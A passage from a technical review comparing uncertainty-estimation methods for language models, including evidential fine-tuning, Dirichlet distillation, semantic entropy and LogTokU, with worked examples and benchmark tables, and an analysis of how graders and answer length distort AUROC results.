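where t_k is the average log-probability of letter k under the target. With four letters, t_k is −0.0003 for the correct letter and −9.8 for each wrong one, so evidence for a wrong letter is very costly. Training averages L over the draws and adds λ times the KL divergence between the network's gamma distribution and a fixed prior.

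For language models, the prior peaks at 100 and has a variance of 5. Chun and colleagues chose a peak above 1 because they expected evidential training to produce larger gaps between right and wrong logits than cross-entropy does, and they confirmed this on a small image classifier. They fixed the variance at 5 to keep the prior from being too strong, but this gives a standard deviation of only 2.2, a narrow range around 100.

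We can work out what this loss teaches the network. Suppose a group of questions all have the logits 4, 0, −1 and −2 and look alike to the network. Letter A is right on some of them and B on the rest. With b = 1 and λ = 1, the setting used for Llama, the expected loss is lowest at these values:

| How often A is right | Average scaling factor | Total strength | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
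| Always | 100 | 405 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 84 | 340 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 51 | 207 | 0.98 |

Total strength falls as errors become more common, so it can rank questions by risk. In effect, the network learns to predict mistakes from the model's hidden state. But the probabilities barely change, and 0.98 is a very poor estimate for an answer that is right half the time. A different learned value of b could reduce this overconfidence. Chun and colleagues evaluated how well ETN ranks answers, not its calibration, so a developer who wants to use the probabilities should measure their ECE first.

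### RACE and OpenBookQA

Chun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset's training questions with cross-entropy. They then used the validation questions to adapt each method and the test questions to score it. The table shows the OpenBookQA results in percent. MC-dropout switches off random parts of the network during prediction and averages 20 passes.

| Method | Accuracy | AUPR: maximum probability | AUPR: total strength | AUROC: maximum probability | AUROC: total strength |
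|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.1 | 96.9 | – | 81.9 | – |
| MC-dropout | 86.4 | 97.2 | – | 83.0 | – |
| Evidential fine-tuning | 80.3 | 85.6 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 48.6 |
| IB-EDL | 81.6 | 94.3 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 63.7 |
| ETN | 88.8 | 97.2 | 94.6 | 83.2 | 73.6 |

(The paper calls total strength "uncertainty mass", a name that others give to vacuity. With four letters throughout, the two rank answers identically, in opposite directions.)

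The AUPR figures look better than they are because they count correct answers as the positive cases. For a model with ETN's accuracy, a random score would already reach about 88%, and ETN's total strength closes only about half the gap between that and 100%. AUROC does not depend on accuracy in this way, and it shows a clearer difference between the two measures, with 73.6% for total strength and 83.2% for maximum probability.

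When confidence is measured by maximum probability, ETN, MC-dropout and ordinary fine-tuning are practically tied. ETN got about 56 of OpenBookQA's 500 test questions wrong, and with so few errors an AUROC can easily be off by 2 points. On RACE, ETN has a higher AUPR than ordinary fine-tuning (97.6% against 97.05%) but a lower AUROC (85.0% against 87.6%).

The table also lacks the most obvious baseline, the original model's maximum probability, so we cannot tell whether ETN improved on it. ETN cannot change accuracy, so the original model must also have scored 88.8%. The row for ordinary fine-tuning has 87.1% because that model received further training on the validation questions.

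Total strength was the less useful of ETN's two scores in every language-model test. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 7 to 18 points below that of maximum probability on both datasets, with Llama and with Google's Gemma 2 9B. Chun and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish familiar questions from questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Maximum probability beat mutual information in all four combinations of model and dataset. A developer can already get a maximum probability score, the kind that worked best, from a model without adapting it.

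### Why IB-EDL lost accuracy

IB-EDL's accuracy ended 7 points below the starting model's on OpenBookQA and nearly 4 below it on RACE. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, IB-EDL hardly changed accuracy, but they trained with its loss from the start on the full training set. Chun and colleagues applied it to a model already trained with cross-entropy. Overfitting is likely because they used the much smaller validation set and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on those same questions.

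A later comparison supports that explanation. In *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2 7B with IB-EDL on the full training sets and got 90.8% accuracy on OpenBookQA, compared with 90.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. So IB-EDL does not generally harm accuracy, but it seems a poor choice for adapting a finished model with a few hundred examples.

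Chun and colleagues report an AUPR of 51.3% for Laplace-LoRA on OpenBookQA, at an accuracy of 86.1%. If correct answers are the positive cases, even the worst possible ranking, with every wrong answer above every right one, would give an AUPR of about 68% at that accuracy. The reported figure must come from an error or from a different definition of the positive cases, so it isn't evidence against Laplace-LoRA.

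### One scaling factor for every question

Temperature scaling is like ETN, but with the same factor for every question and an ordinary softmax. Li and colleagues left it out of their comparison, but Akturk and colleagues, who include two of IB-EDL's inventors, tested it. The table gives ECE in percentage points for Qwen2 7B.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | IB-EDL |
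|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 13.1 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 14.4 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.6 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| RACE | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| SciQ | 4.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Temperature scaling beat IB-EDL on five of the six datasets and Laplace-LoRA on all of them. Akturk and colleagues' own method adds the logits of a smaller model, scaling each model's logits by a separate factor. The method lowered the ECE on OpenBookQA to 3.1 with about 22% more computation, and a few hundred labelled questions were generally enough to fit the two factors.

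Neither method produces a second number that measures how much evidence supports an answer. Temperature scaling corrects the model's average confidence, but it cannot distinguish a confident answer with much support from one with little. Anyone who wants well-calibrated probabilities on familiar questions should still try it before any evidential method.

### What a spread of predictions adds

ETN's target strength of 10,000 is chosen by hand, whereas distillation measures a strength for each input from the disagreement among a teacher's predictions.

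Suppose a teacher classifies a film review four times and gives "positive" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. For another review it gives 0.76, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.74. Both sets average 0.75, and a student that learned only the average would treat the reviews alike. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, use the spread to recover the strength. If a class has a mean probability m and a variance s² across the predictions, the matching Dirichlet has

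alpha_0 = m(1 − m) / s² − 1

They calculate this for each class and average the results. The first review gets a strength of about 10 and the second about 2,800.

Several differing predictions limit the evidence because the Dirichlet distribution that best fits them has a finite strength, whereas a hard label has no spread and sets no limit. Shen and colleagues attribute the faults of evidential deep learning to the fact that it ignores uncertainty about the model itself. They suggest distillation as a possible remedy, though it makes the procedure more complicated.

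### Prompt ensembles and Laplace-LoRA as teachers

Nemani and colleagues use two kinds of teacher. One comes from Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, and asks the same model to classify a text with 10 to 20 differently worded instructions that mean the same thing. It needs only the class probabilities and doesn't change the model. A small labelled set determines the weight w_n of each prompt by maximising

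Σ_n w_n ℓ_n − Σ_n w_n ln w_n

where ℓ_n is the average log-probability that prompt n gives the correct labels. The second term stops one prompt from taking all the weight. The solution makes each weight proportional to exp(ℓ_n), so two prompts with averages of −0.2 and −0.5 get weights of 0.57 and 0.43.

The other teacher is Laplace-LoRA, from Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. It turns a single fine-tuned model into a source of many predictions:

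1. Fine-tune the LoRA weights in the ordinary way.
2. Measure F, how sharply the training loss curves around the result. Weights that the data determine closely have high curvature.
3. Treat the weights as Gaussian, centred on their trained values, with covariance Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹. Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets how far the weights can stray where the data say little.
4. For a new input, calculate J, the gradients of the logits with respect to the weights. The logits then have covariance JΣJᵀ.
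5. Draw sets of logits from this Gaussian and apply softmax to each.

The full curvature matrix would be far too large even for the roughly 6 million LoRA weights in Llama 2 7B, so the method approximates it layer by layer. Fitting this approximation added 1–5% to training memory. On OpenBookQA, the method lowered Llama 2's ECE from 16.1 to 6.4 points and left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 79%.

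The spread across prompts shows how sensitive the model is to wording, but a model can be consistently wrong whatever the wording. The spread in Laplace-LoRA reflects how well the fine-tuning data determined the LoRA weights. It doesn't reflect gaps in the original training data, because the method treats the model's other weights as certain. A student learns its total strength from its teacher's spread, so that strength has the same limits.

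### Training the student

For each training text, the teacher makes N predictions, with p_nk the probability that prediction n gives class k. The student makes one pass, sets alpha_k = softplus(z_k) + 1, and updates its LoRA weights to lower

L = −ln Γ(alpha_0) + Σ_k ln Γ(alpha_k) − Σ_k (alpha_k − 1) Σ_n w_n ln p_nk

This is ETN's formula with the teacher's average log-probability in place of t_k. For Laplace-LoRA, every draw has equal weight. If the alphas could take any positive values, the loss would be lowest where ψ(alpha_k) − ψ(alpha_0) equals that average for every class. Because the formula averages logarithms, a single prediction with a probability very near zero can dominate the average, so it is sensible to set a lower limit on the teacher's probabilities.

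The loss does not include labels, which Nemani and colleagues used only to decide when to stop training. In principle, a developer could therefore also train on unlabelled text from the system's real users.

Because of the added 1, the student can represent mild disagreement between prompts but not a sharp split. Suppose half the prompts yield a probability of 1 that a review is positive, and the other half yield a probability of 1 that it is negative. The teacher's mutual information is then ln 2, or 0.69. A Dirichlet can match this only with alphas close to zero, which concentrate the probability near the two extremes. The student's alphas cannot go below 1, so its mutual information for two classes cannot exceed 0.19.

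### Speed and calibration

Nemani and colleagues used Mistral 7B as both teacher and student on four tasks: classifying Amazon product reviews and SST2 film reviews as positive or negative, YouTube comments as spam or not, and Yahoo questions into ten topics. The Dirichlet student was 11 times as fast as the prompt ensemble on YouTube, 14 times on SST2, 17 times on Amazon and 36 times on Yahoo. The 5,000 Yahoo test questions took the ensemble 2 hours 44 minutes and the student about four and a half minutes.

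The whole speed-up comes from distillation. The researchers also trained a softmax student, which learns only the teacher's average probabilities, and it was almost exactly as fast. The table compares the ECE of the teachers and students in percentage points.

| Dataset | Prompt ensemble | Its softmax student | Its Dirichlet student | Laplace-LoRA | Its softmax student | Its Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
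| Amazon | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| SST2 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| YouTube | 3.1 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Yahoo | 19.4 | 12.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The Dirichlet student was not consistently better calibrated than the softmax student. When the teacher was the prompt ensemble, the Dirichlet student had the lower ECE on three of the four datasets, but on YouTube its ECE was 0.097, against 0.015 for the softmax student. When the teacher was Laplace-LoRA, which was more accurate than the prompt ensemble on every dataset, the softmax student had the lower ECE on three of the four, though some of the gaps were tiny. The two students' accuracies never differed by more than 1 percentage point.

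Underconfidence probably explains the YouTube result. The student's total strength was between 2 and 12 for every test comment. With two classes, a strength of 12 limits the top probability to 0.92, and a strength of 4 limits it to 0.75. The student was right 90% of the time, so many of its probabilities must have been too low. When the researchers used one fixed strength for all comments, ECE was lowest at around 100, well above the strengths the student had learned.

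### Penalties that make calibration worse

A penalty that pulls the Dirichlet towards the uniform one, like the KL penalty in evidential fine-tuning, worsened calibration in distillation. With Laplace-LoRA as teacher, it raised the student's ECE from 1.0 to 5.3 points on Amazon, from 1.9 to 6.7 on SST2, from 2.1 to 11.1 on YouTube and from 1.2 to 15.7 on Yahoo. Accuracy changed by at most half a point.

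Disagreement among the teacher's predictions already limits the student's evidence, so the penalty pushes total strength below what those predictions support. The penalty also pulls the class probabilities towards equality. If the student became underconfident as a result, one would expect almost unchanged accuracy and a much higher ECE.

Fixing the total strength at five times the number of classes worked better. It gave the best calibration of all the variants on two of the four datasets, SST2 and YouTube, with ECEs of 0.3 and 1.8. But vacuity is then 0.2 for every input, so the student's output no longer shows how much evidence supports each prediction, which is what the Dirichlet was meant to add.

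### When the aleatoric score also detects unfamiliar text

Nemani and colleagues then tested whether models trained on Amazon reviews had higher uncertainty on the other datasets. If the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty works, unfamiliar text should raise the epistemic score, and it should raise the aleatoric score only if it is ambiguous.

With the prompt ensemble's student, both scores rose. On film reviews, each had an AUROC of 0.82 for telling them apart from Amazon reviews. On YouTube comments, the aleatoric score did better, at 0.99 against 0.90. (Both scores were also high on Yahoo, but entropies over ten classes and over two are not comparable.)

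On YouTube, the student's average aleatoric score was 0.57 and its average epistemic score only 0.03. The Dirichlet with alpha = (8, 8) gives similar scores, 0.66 and 0.03, whereas one with no evidence, (1, 1), gives 0.50 and 0.19. So for comments unlike anything in its training data, the student's scores typically indicated a fair amount of conflicting evidence rather than a lack of evidence.

Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, suspect that the uniform-Dirichlet penalty links the two kinds of uncertainty in evidential models. The penalty cannot be the only cause, because this student was trained without one. Part of the pattern came from the teacher, whose aleatoric score also detected the YouTube comments, with an AUROC of 0.85. On film reviews, however, the teacher's epistemic score did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.47,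 so the student did not copy its 0.82 there from the teacher. Nemani and colleagues attribute that score to early stopping or to the Dirichlet output itself.

The Dirichlet student is still useful for flagging unfamiliar text. Its total entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 on film reviews and 0.96 on YouTube comments, compared with 0.45 and 0.92 for the softmax student. But a system should not use the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide what to do next. If it looked up information when the epistemic part was high and offered several answers when the aleatoric part was high, it would treat many unfamiliar inputs as questions with several good answers.

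### Choosing between them

ETN suits a developer who needs a fine-tuned classifier to keep its exact answers, and who has access to its hidden states and a few hundred labelled questions that were not used for training. It takes little computation to train and can be removed without affecting the model. The first baseline is the original model's maximum probability, before and after temperature scaling. ETN is worth keeping only if its scores rank errors better than that baseline on a separate test set.

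Distillation requires much more computation, since the teacher has to process the whole training set several times. It makes sense when a sampling method already gives better uncertainty estimates than a single pass but is too slow to use, and when the system will handle enough requests to justify the computation spent on training. The softmax student is the natural one to try first. The Dirichlet student is worth testing if the system will receive unfamiliar inputs, as long as it remains well calibrated. For a system with little traffic, a developer can skip the student and calculate the strength from the teacher's predictions with Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki's formula.

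Neither method is ready to use for free text. ETN needs a fixed set of answers whose logits it can scale together. Distillation has a further problem, because language-model students usually learn from one sampled answer per prompt. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds that such students systematically underestimate how much the teacher's answers vary. The teacher would have to supply several answers to each prompt, and the student would need a way to identify which answers mean the same thing.

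## Sampling and semantic entropy compared with evidential scores

The scores described so far come from a single answer or prediction. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. It needs no training, its simplest form needs no logits, and it works on free text, where researchers have hardly tested evidential training. The LogTokU paper reports that its single-pass score outperforms semantic entropy by a wide margin, but that result comes from one benchmark, and most of the margin disappears when a different program grades the answers.

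### How semantic entropy works

For each question:

1. Sample several answers, usually ten, at a temperature above zero so that they can differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be. A natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, makes the comparison.
3. Add up the model's probabilities for the different answers in each group, then divide by the total so that the groups sum to 1.
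4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

Suppose ten samples of "What is the capital of Australia?" contain six different wordings.

| Answer | Times sampled | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.30 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | 0.15 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 1 | 0.10 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.20 | Sydney |
| It's Sydney | 1 | 0.08 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.07 | Melbourne |

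The groups have probabilities of 0.55, 0.28 and 0.07, which become 0.61, 0.31 and 0.08 after rescaling. Their entropy is 0.86. The entropy over the six ungrouped wordings is 1.66, so almost half of the apparent uncertainty is about how to phrase the answer.

If the model returns only text, one can instead compute discrete semantic entropy by counting the samples in each group. The groups then have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90.

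Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in 2023, in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024.

### What has improved since

The main drawback is the extra computation, since ten samples take about ten times as much as one answer. To reduce this, Kossen and colleagues proposed a linear classifier in 2024 that predicts from the model's hidden states whether semantic entropy would be high. Training the classifier requires many sampled answers but no correctness labels. Once trained, it needs only one pass, but it can't detect anything that semantic entropy would miss.

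Grouping also treats two answers as either the same or different in meaning, so it can't capture partial similarity. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of temperatures described as "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate". Its method, Spectral Uncertainty, turns each answer into a vector and calculates the similarity of every pair, from 0 to 1. It then divides the matrix of similarities by the number of answers and calculates the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues.

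If every pair has a similarity of exactly 0 or 1, the eigenvalues are the group shares. For the Canberra example they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is again 0.90. Partial similarity changes the result. Suppose half the answers have one meaning, half have another, and the similarity between the halves is 0.8. The eigenvalues are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.69 under strict grouping.

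Semantic entropy also produces a single number, which is high both for an ambiguous question and for a question the model can't answer. Walha and colleagues separate these two cases with an idea Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024. A second model rewrites the question in several more specific ways, and the first model answers each version. "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could refer to a team or a player. If the model always names the Yankees for the team and Yogi Berra for the player, all the disagreement among its answers comes from the question's ambiguity.

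The calculation separates expected entropy from mutual information, as it does for a Dirichlet, but reverses the aleatoric and epistemic labels. Mutual information counts as aleatoric here because it measures disagreement between versions of the question, and the entropy that remains within each version counts as epistemic. In the baseball example, with two equally common versions, the aleatoric part is 0.69 and the epistemic part is zero.

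The table gives AUROCs in percent for recognising ambiguous questions and for predicting wrong answers. For ambiguity, the last two columns use only the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

| Task and dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Hou and colleagues' method | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | Phi-4 | 53.3 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 46.1 | 59.5 | 60.4 |
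| Errors, TriviaQA | Phi-4 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| Errors, TriviaQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 71.6 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Errors, Natural Questions | Phi-4 | 76.2 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| Errors, Natural Questions | Llama 4 Maverick | 70.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 |

The rewritten questions clearly help with ambiguity, although 60% on real questions with the larger model is still weak. The gains in predicting errors are harder to interpret because semantic entropy used 10 answers per question, while the other two methods used up to 100 (10 for each of up to 10 versions of the question). Part of their advantage may come from the extra answers.

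Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, separate the two uncertainties by changing the model instead of the question. They add small random noise to the weight matrices that control attention, replacing each matrix W with

W + U′εᵀ

where U′ contains a few of the directions in which W acts most strongly and ε is the noise. They then apply the same entropy split to the predictions of several perturbed copies at each token of an answer. Here, disagreement between the copies is the epistemic part. Adding up the tokens gives a score for the answer.

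TokUR needs access to the weights but no training. Its developers choose how much noise to add to the weights, so the size of the epistemic score depends partly on that choice. In Laplace-LoRA, the fine-tuning data determine how far the weights can vary.

### Consistent errors

If a model gives the same answer in all ten samples, semantic entropy is zero, even if the answer is wrong. Ma and colleagues consider this the main weakness of sampling, because agreement between answers does not show that the model knows the subject. More samples help only if the model sometimes gives another answer. If it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all ten samples will agree in about 60% of cases.

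How often agreement is misleading depends on how the model was trained. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured whether the share of samples in the largest group matches the model's accuracy, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets. The two matched reliably only for base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and only when these models answered in a word or a sentence. When 70% of such a model's samples agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time.

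Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its loss by making every wording of that meaning less likely, so training should remove the error if the correction is easy to learn. To make the correction, the model has to predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will give. That is difficult if it reaches the answer through a long chain of reasoning, and both reasoning and instruction tuning with reinforcement learning did make calibration worse. Most deployed models have had such tuning, so a developer should use labelled questions to measure how often unanimous answers are wrong.

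False information in the prompt causes similar errors. When Zhou and colleagues added misleading passages to questions, the share of correct answers among the 15 samples fell close to zero for many questions. If the samples all repeat the passage's claim, semantic entropy will be low, so it will fail to flag these errors, as LogTokU's epistemic score did.

An evidential score could in principle flag a consistent error that rests on little evidence. Such an error would fall in LogTokU's quadrant II, where the model has a clear favourite but weak evidence for it. However, Ma and colleagues count such cases as reliable when they score answers. Evidence also measures how familiar an answer is rather than whether it is true, so a widely repeated falsehood may have plenty of support in the training data.

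Probes trained on labelled answers have an advantage here because the labels show which familiar claims are false. On TruthfulQA, the best probe in Zhou and colleagues' tests reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79 across three models, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for LogTokU. The probes' success depends on having labels for similar questions.

### Several right answers and several wordings

Both approaches can also assign high uncertainty to correct answers. If ten samples name ten different presidents in response to "name a president", semantic entropy is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, although every answer is correct. Grouping by meaning merges different wordings of the same answer but keeps different correct answers separate.

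Scores based on token probabilities also count uncertainty about wording as uncertainty about the answer. A model may give nearly all its probability to Paris as France's capital, but split it evenly between "Paris is France's capital" and "France's capital is Paris". The first token then has a probability of about 0.5 and high entropy. LogTokU should avoid this mistake by putting such a token in quadrant IV, provided the average logit is a good measure of the model's support for its options.

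### LogTokU's experiment on TruthfulQA

Ma and colleagues compared LogTokU with six other scores on six Llama models. They counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.5 against the reference answers on BLEURT, a trained model that rates how similar two texts are. LogTokU, maximum probability and token entropy scored the model's most likely answer. The other four scores used ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Length-normalised entropy averages the samples' negative log-probabilities per token, and lexical similarity measures how many words the samples share. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

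| Score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 61.4 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Token entropy | 64.3 | 72.5 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 41.2 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 47.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 49.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 62.9 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 49.4 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 57.8 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
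| Lexical similarity | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| LogTokU | 71.8 | 79.8 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 69.7 |

LogTokU had the highest AUROC on every model, averaging 73.0%, against 67.5% for token entropy and 54.4% for semantic entropy. Token entropy, which also uses one pass but no Dirichlet distribution, accounts for 13 of the 18.5 points between LogTokU and semantic entropy, so most of that gap does not come from the Dirichlet distribution.

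The paper's appendix repeats the experiment with a different marker. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged whether each answer matched the references.

| Score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 55.3 | 59.0 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 55.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 54.0 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 56.8 |
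| LogTokU | 59.1 | 61.9 | 56.7 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 61.0 |

LogTokU's average fell to 61.0% and semantic entropy's rose to 56.9%, which shrank LogTokU's lead from 18.5 points to 4.1. On Llama 2 70B, discrete semantic entropy scored 0.02 points higher than LogTokU. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so an AUROC near 60% has a margin of error of about ±4 points. LogTokU's lead over semantic entropy in the second table is therefore modest, although it holds on all six models.

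The choice of marker thus matters more here than the choice between LogTokU and token entropy. Neither marker is fully reliable. A small judge makes mistakes, and it is instructed to use only the reference answers, so it may reject a true answer that isn't on the list. But random marking errors would pull every AUROC towards 50%, and semantic entropy's AUROC moved further above 50% on most of the models, so the two markers must differ systematically.

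### Why semantic entropy was near chance

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and dataset. Their datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic word problems, but did not include TruthfulQA.

The sampling settings probably don't explain the difference, because Walha and colleagues also drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.5, and semantic entropy reached 70–85% in their tests on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. That temperature does hide some disagreement between samples. If a model puts 80% of its probability on one answer and 20% on another, and each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the split to 94% and 6%. Ten samples then all agree 55% of the time instead of 11%.

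The dataset is a better explanation for the variation in semantic entropy's AUROC. Semantic entropy scored higher on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA in *HARP*, *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, and the follow-up to LogTokU.

| Source | Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HARP* (2025) | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0% | 76.1% |
| *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025) | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.7% | 75.7% |
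| *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* | Llama 2 70B | 53.9% | 65.8% |
| *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* | GPT-4 | 49.6% | 57.6% |

TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles. A model that has often read the false answer will tend to repeat it, so entropy is low even though the answer is wrong. The true answer, that nothing much happens, can take many forms that don't entail each other, so entropy can be high when the model is right. Both effects make semantic entropy worse at detecting errors. It is better suited to trivia questions, which usually have one short answer, because a model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to guess differently each time.

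The follow-up from LogTokU's own group also shows that LogTokU's lead depends on the dataset. On Llama 2 70B, LogTokU beat semantic entropy on TruthfulQA by 72.2% to 53.9%. It scored slightly lower on BioASQ (59.0% against 59.9%) and TriviaQA (64.4% against 65.8%), but both differences were well within the reported margins. BLEURT graded the TruthfulQA answers and a language model graded the other two datasets, which may have contributed to the varying results.

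Results on a benchmark like TruthfulQA can show which score best ranks answers to that kind of question, according to the grader used, but not whether one family of methods is better in general.

### When length affects both the score and the marking

Answer length can make a score look better than it is. If longer answers get worse scores and the grader is also more likely to reject them, the scores will agree with the grader's judgments even when neither depends on whether the answers are true.

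Many scores depend on length. *ChemAU* (2025) points out that the product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer grows, even if a longer answer means the same as a shorter one. The usual correction takes the geometric mean, as *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes:

(p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T)^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens. Two tokens with a probability of 0.8 have a product of 0.64 and a geometric mean of 0.8. Ten tokens at 0.95 have a lower product, 0.60, but a higher mean, 0.95. The correction can therefore favour padding, since predictable filler raises the average.

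LogTokU averages the 25 least reliable tokens, which creates its own length effect. Suppose token reliabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 20 in every answer. The 25 lowest then average about 10 in a 25-token answer, 5 in a 50-token answer and 2.5 in a 100-token answer. The longest answer scores a quarter as high as the shortest, although its tokens are no less reliable overall.

This selection effect may explain part of LogTokU's result on TruthfulQA, where the reference answers are short and BLEURT may give long answers lower scores. Averaging all the tokens removes the effect, and on Llama 2 13B it eliminated nearly all of LogTokU's lead over token entropy. But selecting tokens may also help by finding the ones that state facts, and Ma and colleagues did not report how well length alone predicts whether BLEURT rates an answer as correct.

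Markers based on shared words have a clearer bias. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference have in common, in order. It then combines the sequence's share of each text into an F1 score. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, follow a common practice and count an answer as correct if this score is above 0.3. With the reference "Canberra", they give these results:

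| Answer | ROUGE-L | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| It's Canberra | 0.67 | Correct |
| Canberra is the capital | 0.40 | Correct |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.29 | Wrong |

When the reference is one word, the marker rejects any answer longer than five words, even a correct one. It can also accept wrong answers, such as "New York State", which scores 0.67 against the reference "New York City".

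Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models on three datasets. The log-likelihood of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.618 for semantic entropy. Log-likelihood sums the log-probabilities of the tokens, so it penalises longer answers, as the marker does. Dividing it by the number of tokens lowered its average AUROC to 0.646. This drop is consistent with the length penalty having raised the AUROC, but doesn't prove it.

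Semantic entropy was also at a disadvantage in this test because its ten answers came from diverse beam search, which is designed to find likely answers that differ from each other. These answers are not random samples, so their disagreement is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. A method that measures similarity between ordinary random samples averaged 0.695.

A developer can check for length effects by using the number of tokens in each answer as a score. If length alone has an AUROC of 0.68 and the new score has 0.70, the new score adds little. The developer can also compare AUROCs among answers of similar length and grade a few hundred answers by hand.

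### Independent tests

Few researchers outside LogTokU's group have included it in their comparisons. Zhou and colleagues did, and also tested mathematics. They asked for the shortest possible answers, which leaves few tokens to choose between. The table compares LogTokU with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Model | Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
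| Fanar 9B | Log-probability | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
| Fanar 9B | LogTokU | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.666 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Log-probability | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LogTokU | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Log-probability | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
| Gemma 3 12B | LogTokU | 0.489 | 0.611 | 0.791 |

LogTokU's results on TruthfulQA are well below the 70–80% that Ma and colleagues reported, and closer to their results with the language-model judge. On mathematics, LogTokU was better by 0.11 for Gemma but worse for the other two models. It did somewhat better against a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true, beating it in six of the nine comparisons. This test did not include semantic entropy.

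In the other independent test, by Zhu and colleagues, LogTokU beat self-certainty on some datasets but not others. Neither test supports using LogTokU without first checking it on the task.

Tests on longer reasoning often leave out evidential scores. Zhang and colleagues compared TokUR with 11 other methods, none of them evidential, on three sets of mathematics problems. The problems in MATH500 and DeepScaleR are harder than the school-level ones in GSM8K. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent, first for Llama 3.2 1B and then for Llama 3.1 8B.

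| Score | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
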